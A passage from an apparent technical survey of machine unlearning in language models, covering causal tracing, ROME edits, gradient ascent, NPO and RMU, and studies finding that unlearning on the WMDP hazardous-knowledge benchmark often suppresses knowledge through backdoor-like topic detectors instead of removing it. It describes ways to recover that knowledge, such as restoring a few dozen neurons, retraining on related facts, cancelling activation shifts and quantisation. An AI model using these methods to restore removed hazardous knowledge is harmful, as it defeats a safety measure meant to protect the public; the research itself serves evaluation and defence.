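| Replace the answer | Training five layers | 0.775 | 0.777 |
| Erase the answer | ROME | 0.857 | 0.858 |
| Erase the answer | Training five layers | 0.698 | 0.700 |
| Fact forcing | ROME | 0.422 | 0.425 |
| Fact forcing | Training five layers | 0.634 | 0.666 |

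Fact forcing produced the largest improvement, 3.2 percentage points. Hase and colleagues attribute it to the noisy subject, because changing the target answer or switching between raising and lowering its probability made little difference. This suggests that a trace partly reflects how a model recovers from noise in the subject, which differs somewhat from how it recalls the fact without that noise.

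Even for the 74 facts with effects concentrated in a few layers, tracing barely improved predictions of how well ROME edits would work, raising $R^2$ from 0.927 to 0.929. So the spread of most facts across every layer probably doesn't explain why tracing helps so little. The researchers got similar results with GPT-2 XL, with a second set of facts, and when they set activations to zero instead of restoring them. But all the facts were short English statements, and neither model had more than six billion weights.

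### Overriding a fact

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information from other layers. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

Suppose that layers 14 to 18 together add 8 to the score of "Seattle" when a model reads about the Space Needle, and that no other city scores above 2. An engineer edits layer 6 so that its output raises the score of "Paris" to 14. The model now gives "Paris" a probability of more than 99%, a nearly perfect rewrite score. But the weights of the later layers haven't changed, and if those layers respond to the subject as before, they still add 8 to "Seattle". The engineer could also "erase" the answer by making layer 6 subtract 8 from the score of "Seattle". Both edits succeed even though layer 6 played no part in storing the fact.

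Causal tracing would correctly identify layers 14 to 18 as the source of "Seattle", but it would be of little use for choosing where to edit, because it examines activations that the existing weights produce, while the edit adds something new. Hase and colleagues still credit causal tracing with showing that the last token of the subject's name matters, and ROME works better on average when it edits the model's response at that token than at others.

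But the difference between activations and weights can't be the whole explanation, because a similar mismatch appears when both the search and the intervention concern activations. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examined a method that makes a model more truthful by shifting the outputs of selected attention heads as it runs. The method usually selects heads whose activations let a classifier accurately tell true statements from false ones. The paper instead picked 24 heads at random and searched for the best intervention on each one alone. Five of these single-head interventions worked as well as interventions on 16 heads at once, and none of the five heads had high classifier accuracy. Careful optimisation can apparently make a component control a behaviour even if the component had no special role in it.

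Hase and colleagues acknowledge a problem with the idea of overriding. Swapping a transformer's layers around usually damages it badly, so it should matter where information enters the stream. They left the explanation as a hypothesis, and testing it properly would require a model in which the researchers already knew which weights had learned a fact.

### When the location is known

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) built models of this kind. They used TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about fictional authors, with 10% as the forget set and the rest as the retain set. Their models were versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B trained to follow instructions.

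The researchers first tested three existing methods for choosing which weights to change. Each method ranked the output vectors of the feed-forward neurons (the *value vectors*) by their apparent relevance to the forget set, and the researchers applied the same unlearning procedure to the top 10%. Their score combined forgetting and retention over the whole course of unlearning, with higher being better. All three methods did worse than choosing 10% of the vectors at random. In Llama they scored 0.491 to 0.525, while the random choice scored 0.529. In OLMo they scored 0.508 to 0.542, while the random choice scored 0.582.

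The methods might simply have chosen the wrong vectors. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues made sure they knew the right ones:

1. They trained a model on the retain set alone, which gave them a never-trained model for comparison.
2. They picked 10% of the value vectors at random from the whole model and trained only those on the forget set. Everything that the model learned about the forget-set authors at this stage had to come from changes to these vectors.
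3. They unlearned the forget set twice from the same starting point, once by changing the vectors that had learned it and once by changing an equally large random set of other vectors.

They did this with four unlearning methods on both models, using five random seeds for each. On the combined measure, the right vectors did better in four of the eight comparisons and worse in the other four. The averages never differed by more than 0.007, and no difference was close to statistically significant (every p-value was above 0.3). Five seeds are too few to rule out a small advantage, but the choice of method mattered far more. In Llama, the averages ranged from about 0.49 to 0.62 across methods.

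Ordinary unlearning methods train only the model's outputs or some of its activations, so knowing the right vectors might not help them. Lee and colleagues therefore trained Llama more directly, making the output of every feed-forward layer match that of the never-trained model. Changing the other vectors reproduced those outputs about as well as changing the right ones. They concluded that there may be no unique set of weights that unlearning has to change.

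This is also the clearest demonstration of overriding. When the researchers changed only the other vectors, the ones that had learned the forget set kept the values they had before unlearning. The model still scored as well on forgetting as it did when those vectors changed. The scores are based on the model's answers, so they can't show whether the two versions would resist relearning equally well.

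The design limits the conclusion in other ways too. In Llama 3.1 8B, 10% of the value vectors is about 46,000 vectors with 188 million weights, which is a lot for 400 questions and answers. A smaller region might give a different result. Lee and colleagues also point out that models don't normally learn facts through a fixed tenth of their value vectors, and that they did not examine attention. Both sets of vectors were scattered at random through the whole model, with roughly the same share in early, middle and late layers, so the experiment could not show whether some layers are better to change than others.

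### Targeting the lookup

Guo, Syed and colleagues found in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024, published at ICML 2025) that the choice of which layers to change can matter a great deal. They separated the parts of a model that look up facts from the parts that extract the answer and write it out. Causal tracing and similar methods rank components by their effect on the output, so Guo and colleagues expected these methods to favour the parts that write out the answer. Changing those parts could leave the fact available inside the model.

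The researchers tested Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B on a dataset that pairs 1,567 athletes with one of three sports. To find the lookup layers, they trained classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer, and chose the feed-forward layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose fastest. They then trained each model to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 of the athletes and keep its answers for the others, changing only those layers. For comparison, they repeated the training on the components that causal tracing selected, on random components, on all feed-forward layers and on the whole model. The lookup layers, the causal tracing selection and the random selection were the same size.

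The edits were trained on one form of prompt, so the researchers used multiple-choice questions to test whether the edits also worked on another. Editing the lookup layers led models to choose the new answer with accuracy more than 40% higher than editing any other selection of components. The researchers also briefly retrained the models on half of the edited athletes and measured how much of the original information returned for the other half. As much as 63% returned when they had edited the components chosen by causal tracing, compared with about 20% for the lookup layers.

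Classifiers could still read the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly after the tracing-based edits, but much less well after the lookup edits. This is consistent with the tracing-based edits leaving the lookup working. It is weaker support than the multiple-choice results, though, because the researchers had used the same kind of classifier to choose the lookup layers.

CounterFact, the set of facts that Meng and colleagues built to test ROME, has too many possible answers for such classifiers. So Guo and colleagues first found the components that act directly on the final scores, and then the feed-forward layers that most influence the answer through those components. Edits to these layers carried over better to multiple-choice questions and paraphrases than edits elsewhere, and they affected similar facts slightly less.

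The advantage did not appear in every experiment. For instance, when the researchers changed the sport of every basketball player, most selections of components performed about equally well. The relearning comparison rests only on the edits to smaller sets of athletes, because retraining on some basketball players naturally restores "basketball" for the rest, and hardly any of the original answers returned after the CounterFact edits, whichever components the researchers had changed. The main experiments also replaced answers instead of deleting them, so a model that resists relearning may just have learned the false answer well.

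### Which sense of location matters

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Lee and colleagues asked whether it helps to change the specific weights that learned a fact, while Guo and colleagues asked at which stage of recall to intervene. Both sets of weights that Lee and colleagues compared covered every stage, so the results could be equal even if lookup layers are the best place to unlearn. Guo and colleagues let all the weights in their chosen layers change, including many unrelated to the target facts, so the advantage of those layers doesn't depend on having found the exact weights that hold each fact.

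They also measured success differently. On Lee and colleagues' measure, a model does well if it stops giving the old answer and keeps the rest of what it knows, so the edit can override the answer at any stage. Multiple-choice questions and relearning are harder tests, because an override that works for one form of question may not work for another. If the lookup no longer supplies the athlete's sport, every later step that depends on it should fail, whatever form the question takes. That would explain why the choice of stage affects robustness but makes little difference on the original prompt.

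This explanation is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it by repeating Lee and colleagues' experiment with relearning as the measure, or by confining the forget set to the lookup layers and comparing unlearning there with unlearning in later layers. *LACUNA* (2026) is a testbed for evaluating how precisely unlearning methods find the right place.

More recent results support choosing whole layers carefully, even when the choice is based on causal tracing. *Where Identity Lives*, an August 2026 preprint, tries to make models that process both images and text forget particular people. It ranked feed-forward layers by their tracing effects and applied unlearning only to the highest-ranked ones. The model then forgot the targets substantially while keeping most of its other knowledge. With random or low-ranked layers, it forgot the targets only when it lost much of its other knowledge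 too. Tracing was misleading for attention, which had a strong tracing effect even though changing it barely reduced what the model knew about the targets.

An engineer should therefore try several candidate regions and compare the results, using a trace to suggest where to start. *Circuit-Diff* similarly tested edits on 1,000 facts in each of eight bands of layers. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) also treats evidence about location as only one factor in choosing which weights to update, and considers whether that choice should change later in unlearning.

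### Whether later training moves a fact

Researchers often trace facts in a *base model*, which has only learned to predict text. Unlearning often starts from an assistant, which developers usually make by giving a base model *post-training* on instructions and preferred answers. If post-training changes where facts are stored, even reliable findings about the base model would be less useful for unlearning.

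*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using a variant of causal tracing. The researchers gave a model pairs of statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and asked whether each was true. They then copied activations from the run on the true statement into the run on the false one, one token and layer at a time, and measured how far the answer shifted from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Averaging these shifts over many pairs showed which tokens and layers affected the answer.

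For Llama 3.1 8B, the maps before and after post-training correlated at 0.98 to 1.00 on all seven sets of statements, including one drawn from post-training data. The results for Mistral 7B were similar. Du and colleagues concluded that post-training doesn't change where a model stores its factual knowledge.

The maps show only which activations influence a true-or-false answer, and Hase and colleagues' results are a reason not to read them as maps of weights. Before comparing the maps, Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to zero, which would make many unimportant positions match automatically. Although the correlations were high, the largest difference at a single position was between 0.2 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

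Copying activations between the two models revealed a change that did not appear in the maps. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but copying in the other direction often failed. Post-training apparently kept the old ways of representing facts and added new ones that the base model could not use.

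## What unlearning changes inside a model

Unlearning is further training, and like post-training, it can leave a model's old ways of computing an answer in place and add something on top. Researchers who have looked inside unlearned models have mostly found this. In some models, the computation goes wrong whenever the forbidden topic comes up, while others seem to work out the answer and then suppress it near the end of the computation. The usual training objectives help explain this, because a model can nearly satisfy them without losing any facts.

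### Making the forget set less likely

*Gradient ascent* is the most direct method. Ordinary training raises the probability that a model gives to its training text, and gradient ascent lowers it. If $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the continuation $y$ of a prompt $x$, training minimises

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

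where $\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}$ is the average over the forget set. This is the term $-L_{\text{forget}}$ from the objective that Deeb and Roger use. It rewards a low probability for the forget text and puts no condition on what the model outputs instead.

For a one-token answer with probability $p$, a small step taken directly on the final scores lowers the right token's score in proportion to $1-p$ and raises every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability. In the Eiffel Tower example, where "Paris" started at 94%, the score changes are proportional to −0.064 for "Paris", +0.047 for "Rome" and +0.017 for "London". The changes are therefore small while the model is confident and largest once it has almost stopped giving the answer. The process has no natural stopping point, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit.

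Gradient descent favours changes that lower the loss quickly, and a single change that works on thousands of texts lowers it faster than thousands of separate changes. Suppose a late layer starts raising the score of some irrelevant token to 15 on every input. "Paris" still scores 9 and still ranks above "Rome" and "London", but its probability drops from 94% to about 0.25%. The correct tokens in every other forget text become less likely in the same way.

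A change this crude makes the model worse on all text, so a retain term would oppose it, though training with both terms might still produce a milder version. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) attributes the general damage that unlearning can do to similarly indiscriminate training, which also penalises common words, as in Eldan and Russinovich's example of "My name is".

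*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) limits how far the process goes. It derives from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. NPO keeps only the rejected half, with the forget set in that role. If $p_0$ is the probability before unlearning, the loss is

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log(1 + r^\beta)\big], \qquad r = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}.$$

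This rewards a low probability relative to the original model, and the reward runs out, because the loss cannot fall below zero. Differentiating it gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by

$$\frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}.$$

At the start, $r = 1$, so the factor is 1 and the two methods push in the same direction. As the forget text becomes less likely, the factor shrinks towards zero.

On long texts, this factor can shrink before the model has forgotten much. Suppose a passage has 100 tokens and each becomes 20% less likely. The probabilities multiply, so the whole passage becomes about five billion times less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is then about 0.19. But a token that started at 94% would still have a probability of 75% and remain the model's first choice. Real changes are less even than this, but a slight loss of confidence throughout a passage can satisfy much of the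 objective.

### Pushing activations off course

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced a method that acts on activations instead of outputs, called *representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU). Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the residual stream at one chosen layer and $h_0(x)$ the same stream in the original model. Leaving out the average over token positions, training minimises

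$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_0(x)\rVert^2 .$$

Here $u$ is a random vector of length 1, fixed throughout training, and $c$ sets the length of the target $c\,u$. The first term pushes the stream toward this target on every forget text, and the second pushes it to stay as it was on the retain text.

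A stream that equalled $c\,u$ exactly would contain nothing about the input, so the objective does seem to call for erasure, at least from the activations at that layer. But a model can get most of the reward without it. Suppose the original stream $h$ for some forget text is at right angles to $u$. The squared distance to the target is then $\lVert h\rVert^2 + c^2$. If the model learns to add $c\,u$ and leaves the rest of the stream alone, the distance falls to $\lVert h\rVert^2$. This removes a share of the forget loss equal to

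$$\frac{c^2}{c^2 + \lVert h\rVert^2}.$$

If the target is ten times as long as the stream, that share is 99%, and erasing the original contents would gain only the remaining 1%. If the two are equally long, the share is half, so there is much more to gain from erasing them.

To keep its activations on the retain text steady, the model must add the vector only when the forbidden topic comes up. A few neurons can do this if they respond to the topic and their output vectors point along $u$. This would work like a *backdoor*, the security term for a behaviour that a particular kind of input switches on.

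The added vector would also disrupt the later layers. They rescale the stream to a standard length before using it, so a vector ten times as long as the rest would shrink the useful part to about a tenth of its normal strength. The facts stored in those layers would become hard to retrieve, but the layers' weights would stay the same because the forget term depends only on the stream at the chosen layer.

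*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post on LessWrong, divides RMU's effect into a shallow part, in which junk floods the residual stream, and a deeper part, in which the knowledge stays inaccessible even without the junk. Clearing the junk made the model mostly coherent again on hazardous topics. It also closed about 71% of the gap to the original model on biology questions and about 45% on cybersecurity questions. "Mostly shallow" therefore fits biology better than cybersecurity, where more than half of the loss remained. Some of the cybersecurity knowledge may be gone, or the clearing may have been imperfect.

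### Which components carry the effect

Hong and colleagues looked for the components responsible for the effect of unlearning in chat- or instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B. They used two unlearning methods, DPO and Gradient Difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. In each model they unlearned ten well-known concepts, using text from OLMo's own training data or from an open replica of Llama's, so the models had very probably seen the material before.

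They then restored one kind of component at a time, across five neighbouring layers, to its state before unlearning. They measured how close the model's vocabulary scores came to those of the original over the next 30 tokens. If $D$ is the mean squared difference from the original model's scores, recovery is

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{restored}}}{D_{\text{unlearned}}}.$$

If unlearning produced a difference of 4 and restoration reduced it to 1, for example, recovery would be 0.75.

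Restoring the late neuron activations brought back most of the original output, while restoring the output vectors did not. Attention also carried part of the effect, since restoring its outputs gave a recovery of at least 0.3 from about layer 15 onward and above 0.4 from layer 27. When attention outputs and neuron activations were restored together, recovery peaked above 0.9 in both models.

Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning changed how the models retrieve knowledge but left the knowledge in the output vectors. The results support the claim about retrieval better than the claim that the knowledge remains. The restored activations came from the original model, so they already contained its answers. A model that had completely lost a fact would also seem to recover it if given late activations from a model that still had it. The experiment shows which components behave differently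 after unlearning, but not whether the unlearned model could still produce the answer by itself.

It also doesn't show whether the neuron activations changed because the neurons' input vectors changed or because the residual stream that reached them did. A change to the input vectors would be a change to stored associations, since the model can't use a value that no key retrieves.

In separate tests of five unlearning methods, Hong and colleagues found that the models' answers to unrelated questions changed along with the targeted ones. The more a method changed the target answers from their original wording, the more it changed the others. MEMIT, an editing method from the same line of work as ROME, kept unrelated answers much closer to the original even when it changed the target answers a lot. These results are consistent with training objectives that reward broad changes.

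Zhang and colleagues studied the same question without looking inside the models. They removed one word or word fragment at a time from a prompt and measured how much less likely the model's answer became:

$$C(x_i, y) = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x \text{ without } x_i),$$

averaged over the tokens of the answer $y$. The tokens with the largest values are the ones that the answer depends on most. They compared these tokens before and after unlearning for three models and six methods, including versions of gradient ascent and NPO, and RMU.

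After unlearning, models answering questions about news articles still relied on largely the same words in 69.6% of cases where they kept the right answer, but in only 35.4% of cases where they lost it. For example, one model correctly answered before unlearning that a pay rise for nurses in Scotland was 6.5%. Afterwards it answered 7%, and words such as "rise" and "Scotland" no longer supported its answer. The difference was much smaller on multiple-choice questions about biology, at 24.3% when models kept the right answer and 18.0% when they lost it.

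Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that unlearning works by disrupting the model's focus on keywords, but the direction of cause is unclear. They calculated which words were important for the answer the model gave, and a wrong answer will often depend on different words from a right one, regardless of why it is wrong.

Their recovery figures are more informative because they come from changing only the prompt, not the weights. Recovery averaged 51.2% on the news articles and 30.7% on the Harry Potter books. RMU had the lowest rates, 9.5% and 14.3%. But if RMU adds junk to the stream whenever a topic comes up, a differently worded prompt on the same topic would still trigger this, so the knowledge could still be in the weights even if prompts recover little of it.

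### A benchmark scored in two ways

Much of the work on unlearning dangerous knowledge uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Li and colleagues released it in 2024 to measure hazardous knowledge and to test methods that remove it. The questions are a proxy because they test knowledge related to what an attacker would need, and the developers filtered out sensitive information before publishing them. RMU, an unlearning method released with the benchmark, lowered scores on WMDP while largely preserving general abilities in subjects such as biology and computer science.

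In TIME's *Researchers Unveil Method to Purge AI of Dangerous Knowledge*, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which helped build the benchmark, accepted that a high score did not prove that a system was dangerous. But he thought a low enough score made it "very likely" that the system was safe.

Shone and Dunlap tested that inference in the second part of their study of neurons, published on 23 November 2026. They examined public models to which other researchers had applied unlearning methods for the cybersecurity part of WMDP, and concluded that most of the methods appeared to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), the study covered 23 models and 1,987 questions.

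Researchers usually score WMDP by having the model choose A, B, C or D. After unlearning, accuracy fell towards the 25% expected from guessing while general performance held up, so unlearning seemed to have worked. Shone and Dunlap also compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the text of the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the original model had got right.

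The two scores can differ because they depend on different parts of the computation. To answer with a letter, a model has to connect the answer it ranks highest with the letter beside it. A disturbance could break that connection and still leave the right answer ranked highest. The probability of a full answer also combines many tokens, so random errors partly cancel out. Other kinds of unlearning can produce a different pattern. The Harry Potter model that Lynch and colleagues examined still did well when it only had to output "A" or "B".

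### Disruption that the topic sets off

Shone and Dunlap found that the unlearning methods that score best on the standard test behave like a backdoor. Infobae reports that after unlearning, certain neurons respond 20 to 100 times more strongly to cybersecurity text than before, but still respond weakly to other text. These neurons add noise that disrupts the computation of the answer.

This is the simple solution that RMU's objective rewards, a topic detector that adds a large vector to the residual stream. It would also explain why these models do well on both halves of the usual evaluation. On cybersecurity questions, the vector acts as noise and lowers the score. On everything else, the detector neurons stay inactive, so general performance hardly changes.

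The design of the benchmark encourages this solution. Methods train on a collection of cybersecurity text, but the test covers cybersecurity in general. A method that removed only what the text contained would leave the model able to answer questions about other facts. Training cannot single out a fact that the text never mentions, so to lower the score on such facts, a method has to act on something they share with the text. The topic is the most obvious candidate.

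Shone and Dunlap attribute unlearning that generalises to backdoor-like mechanisms. According to Infobae, they also suggest that a technique that erased the dangerous information might appear unsuccessful on current tests. If so, a low score is ambiguous at best, and the method with the lowest score may be the one that creates the most effective backdoor.

The same difficulty arises when the standard is a model never trained on the forget text. That model could have learned many of the tested facts from other sources, so it might score well above chance. An unlearned model that scores 25% would then differ from it more than one that scores 35%. Developers who want a model to know nothing about cybersecurity need a forget set that covers everything they want removed, which is much harder to assemble than a sample of text on the subject.

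### Suppression in the late layers

Models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO (a simpler variant of NPO) or TAR (designed to resist attempts to restore the knowledge) seem instead to compute the right answer in the middle layers and suppress it towards the end. The damage extends beyond cybersecurity text.

新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news article on the study, reports that the neurons involved were already active on all kinds of text before unlearning. Afterwards their activations were 3 to 50 times as strong, and hundreds of times as strong with TAR.

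Changing a neuron that is always active affects every prediction, so it is an easy way to lower the probability of the forget text. The gradient-ascent objective rewards lowering that probability, and because its loss has no limit, it keeps rewarding a larger effect. NPO unsurprisingly belongs in the same group, since its first steps are identical to those of gradient ascent. Its loss should limit the damage but would not by itself direct the change elsewhere.

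McGrath and colleagues found that late layers lower the score of the leading token in ordinary models, so an answer that is visible in the middle layers and weaker at the end is not by itself a sign of unlearning. To attribute the drop to unlearning, researchers have to compare it with the drop in the original model at the same layers. The large increases in activation come from such a comparison, and they are too big to be normal variation.

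These results also bear on where to intervene. Guo and colleagues found that edits to the lookup layers were harder to undo than edits elsewhere. Gradient ascent and NPO can change the lookup when they train the whole model, but the evidence from these models suggests that they mostly change the output instead. Their losses reward only a low probability for the right token, which the late layers can produce directly.

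### Restoring a few dozen neurons

Returning neurons to their state before unlearning provides the most direct evidence that answers survived. Each of the tested models has about 460,000 neurons, according to 新智元. In several of them, restoring a few dozen made suppressed correct answers rank first again. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect, Infobae reports.

The random control rules out the possibility that any small step back towards the original model would help. But it is less demanding than it sounds, because unlearning had probably left most neurons nearly unchanged, and restoring those would do little. Hong and colleagues' restoration of the output vectors had the same problem. A stricter control would restore other neurons that unlearning had changed by a similar amount.

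Even with a perfect control, the result would locate the obstruction, not the facts. In the first part of the study, erasing a single fact took between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested. If one fact usually depends on that many neurons, a few dozen are unlikely to hold the answers to a range of cybersecurity questions. Those few dozen neurons more likely produce the obstruction, and once it is gone, the rest of the model supplies the answers from weights that unlearning left largely intact.

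This is better evidence of surviving knowledge than Hong and colleagues had. They restored activations across whole layers, which could carry the original model's answers by themselves. This result involves only a few dozen of 460,000 neurons, about one in 10,000, so much more of the information in the answers has to come from the unlearned model.

The finding also suggests that distributed storage does not necessarily make a fact hard to suppress. The facts may depend on thousands of neurons throughout the model, but they all have to pass through the same stream, which a small number of neurons can disrupt. Localised changes can therefore control whether the model expresses distributed knowledge, and because they are localised, they are easy to reverse.

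### The other nine models

In the remaining nine models, the correct answer ranked first on at most half of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. This does not show that unlearning removed the information from all nine, because a strong enough disturbance would also lower the correct answer's rank.

There is evidence that it did so in some of them. Unlearning shifted the models' activations on cybersecurity questions in a common direction. In models unlearned with the methods K-FADE and CUT, the correct answer ranked first on 32% to 47% of questions, and on 72% to 84% after Shone and Dunlap cancelled the shift, 新智元 reports. Most of the answers these models appeared to have lost were therefore still in them. If these percentages cover the same questions as the main comparison, the K-FADE and CUT models are among the nine.

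How much of the original knowledge such percentages represent depends on how often the original model guessed. Suppose it answered 46% of the questions correctly (an invented figure) and guessed at random whenever it didn't know. It would then have known the answer to 28% and guessed another 18% correctly, so only about 61% of its correct answers would reflect knowledge. On the questions the original model answered correctly, a model that had lost all of this knowledge would rank the right answer first about 25% of the time, compared with about 71% for one that had kept it all but guessed afresh on the rest.

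On these assumptions, "most questions" falls near the middle of the range, so the 14 models would have kept at least about half of what the original knew. The K-FADE and CUT models would have shown some of that knowledge before the correction and nearly all of it afterwards. Real models don't guess at random, and two versions of the same model often make the same guess, which would raise the upper figure above 71%.

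The measurements do not rule out removal for any of the nine that did not recover, but the high recovery that Deeb and Roger measured is a reason to doubt it.

### From ranking an answer to using it

A model can rank the right answer above three wrong ones and still almost never produce it in reply to an open question. For example, it might give the right answer a probability of 4 in a million and the wrong ones 2, 1 and 1 in a million. Calderon and colleagues found a similar gap between ranking and producing answers in models that had never been through unlearning.

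A ranking can also reflect the wording of the options. If the wrong answers to some questions are clumsy or implausible, a model with no information about the subject would still rank the right one higher. Comparing the unlearned models with the originals doesn't solve this, because the wording would help both. Testing a never-trained model would show how much wording alone can affect the ranking. The recoveries after restoration are harder to explain by wording, since it didn't change.

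Shone and Dunlap did not test whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack, as Infobae points out. Giving such help would take several steps in a row, and the disturbance could upset any of them. A model that ranks isolated facts correctly might still be useless for such a task after unlearning. Whether this is enough protection depends on who can access the weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep users from undoing the unlearning, but anyone can modify a model whose weights are public.

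All 23 models were public, and none was a commercial Anthropic system. The neuron count suggests they have around eight billion weights, which would make them small by current standards. Models that share a method or a starting model are likely to behave alike, so the 23 are not independent tests. All of them had unlearned the same subject, cybersecurity, which overlaps heavily with ordinary programming and may therefore be harder to remove than a self-contained topic. RMU's recovery figures differ between biology and cybersecurity, so results from one subject may not carry over to another.

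## What returns after unlearning, and what the return proves

Restoring a few dozen neurons, as Shone and Dunlap did, requires a copy of the model from before unlearning. Other tests require only the unlearned model. Researchers train it a little further, round its weights or reword the questions, then check whether the lost answers come back. An answer that comes back may have been in the weights all along, but the model may also have learned it during the test or guessed it. To tell which happened, researchers need to know how a model that never had the knowledge would do on the same test.

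### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger unlearned a set of facts from a model, retrained it on four-fifths of them and tested it on the remaining fifth. Most of their experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. The facts included the years of major 20th-century events and facts drawn from general exam questions and from WMDP. They used plain sentences for the unlearning and four-option multiple-choice questions for the retraining and tests.

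The argument depends on the retraining facts being independent of the test facts. Suppose the model is retrained on the fact that Juan Carlos became King of Spain in 1975, and the test asks when Franco died. A model that knows Juan Carlos succeeded Franco could infer the answer from the retraining, so a right answer would be poor evidence that it had kept the date of Franco's death. Knowing when Juan Carlos became king would not help the model answer a question about when Pac-Man came out.

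Information theory makes the argument precise. Let $Y$ be the answers to the test questions, $T$ the facts used for retraining and $U(\theta)$ the unlearned weights. Then

$$I(Y;\, T, U(\theta)) = I(Y;\, T) + I(Y;\, U(\theta) \mid T).$$

The left side is the total information that the retraining facts and the weights together contain about the answers. Independence makes the first term on the right zero. Retraining is a computation on $T$ and $U(\theta)$, and no computation can produce information about $Y$ that its inputs lack. So if the retrained model answers better than chance, and the answers can't be inferred from the questions alone, the unlearned weights must still have contained information about the answers.

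Retraining a model on some unlearned facts can bring back unrelated ones if a single change to the model suppresses them all. For example, training on the year associated with Juan Carlos would weaken that change, making the year associated with Pac-Man accessible too. The change that makes some unlearned models produce noise whenever cybersecurity comes up would be of this kind.

Independence is hard to achieve. WMDP contains many overlapping questions, and Deeb and Roger's deliberately strict filter kept only 785 of the 3,260 on biology and cybersecurity. An early version of their paper also included a dataset of invented birthdays in which a few names appeared twice with different dates. Retraining seemed to recover the unlearned birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for two of the three unlearning methods.

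### How much knowledge 88% represents

For facts from the original training, the recovery was at least 88%. This figure is a ratio of two accuracies on the test facts, the unlearned model's and the original model's, both measured after the same retraining. But with four options, a model that knows nothing still gets about 25% right, and the ratio counts those lucky guesses as recovered knowledge. If $A$ is the original model's accuracy, $r$ the ratio and $c$ the accuracy from guessing, the share of above-chance knowledge that returned is

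$$\frac{rA - c}{A - c}.$$

Suppose the original model scores 60% and the unlearned model scores 88% of that, or 52.8%. Subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing leaves 35 and 27.8, so 79% of the above-chance knowledge has returned. If the original model scores only 40%, the same 88% ratio means that 68% has returned. A model that had lost all of the knowledge would still score 25% by guessing, a ratio of 42% in the first case and 63% in the second.

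The scores also have a sampling error, which Deeb and Roger put at up to 5.5 percentage points, about a sixth of the 35 points in the example. They reported the best result from several learning rates and training lengths, which tends to raise the scores a little. Even so, if the original model scored well above chance, most of the knowledge seems to have survived.

The retain set might have prevented more thorough removal, since it penalises broad changes to the model. To check this, Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on knowledge the model was supposed to keep fell to 25%. Retraining still recovered much of the accuracy on the unlearned dates. So the knowledge did not survive simply because unlearning had to keep the rest of the model intact.

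### A comparison with a never-trained model

Deeb and Roger had no copy of Llama 3 that had never seen the facts from its original training. They could compare against a model that had never seen the facts only for the invented birthdays, which they taught Llama 3 themselves. For this comparison, they took the model from before it learned the birthdays and trained it on four-fifths of them. Its accuracy on the remaining birthdays was at most 31.2%, not far above chance.

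For models that had learned the birthdays and then unlearned them, the recovery ratio was below 35% with Gradient Difference and with training on wrong answers, but much higher with RMU. With the first two methods, if the model scored nearly 100% before unlearning, it scored under 35% after unlearning and retraining, close to the never-trained model's accuracy. By this test, those two methods may have removed most of the birthdays.

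Low recovery could also mean that retraining is too weak to expose what remains. Deeb and Roger checked this with a model they knew still contained the birthdays. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half. This lowered accuracy on the target birthdays to 35%, while accuracy on other birthdays was 82%. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the target birthdays to 83%. So retraining can expose hidden birthdays, which makes it more likely that the low recovery in the main experiment reflects removal.

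However, facts a model learns in a short extra stage of training may be easier to remove than facts from its original training. Deeb and Roger suspect the extra stage makes only superficial changes, and warn that tests on such facts can make unlearning look more robust than it is. Their warning also applies to TOFU, the benchmark about fictional authors, because researchers teach its facts to models in the same way.

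### Rounding the weights

Developers often reduce the precision of a model's weights to save memory, a step called *quantisation*. This can undo unlearning, as Zhang and others describe in *Catastrophic failure of LLM unlearning via quantization* (2024), which is cited in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025).

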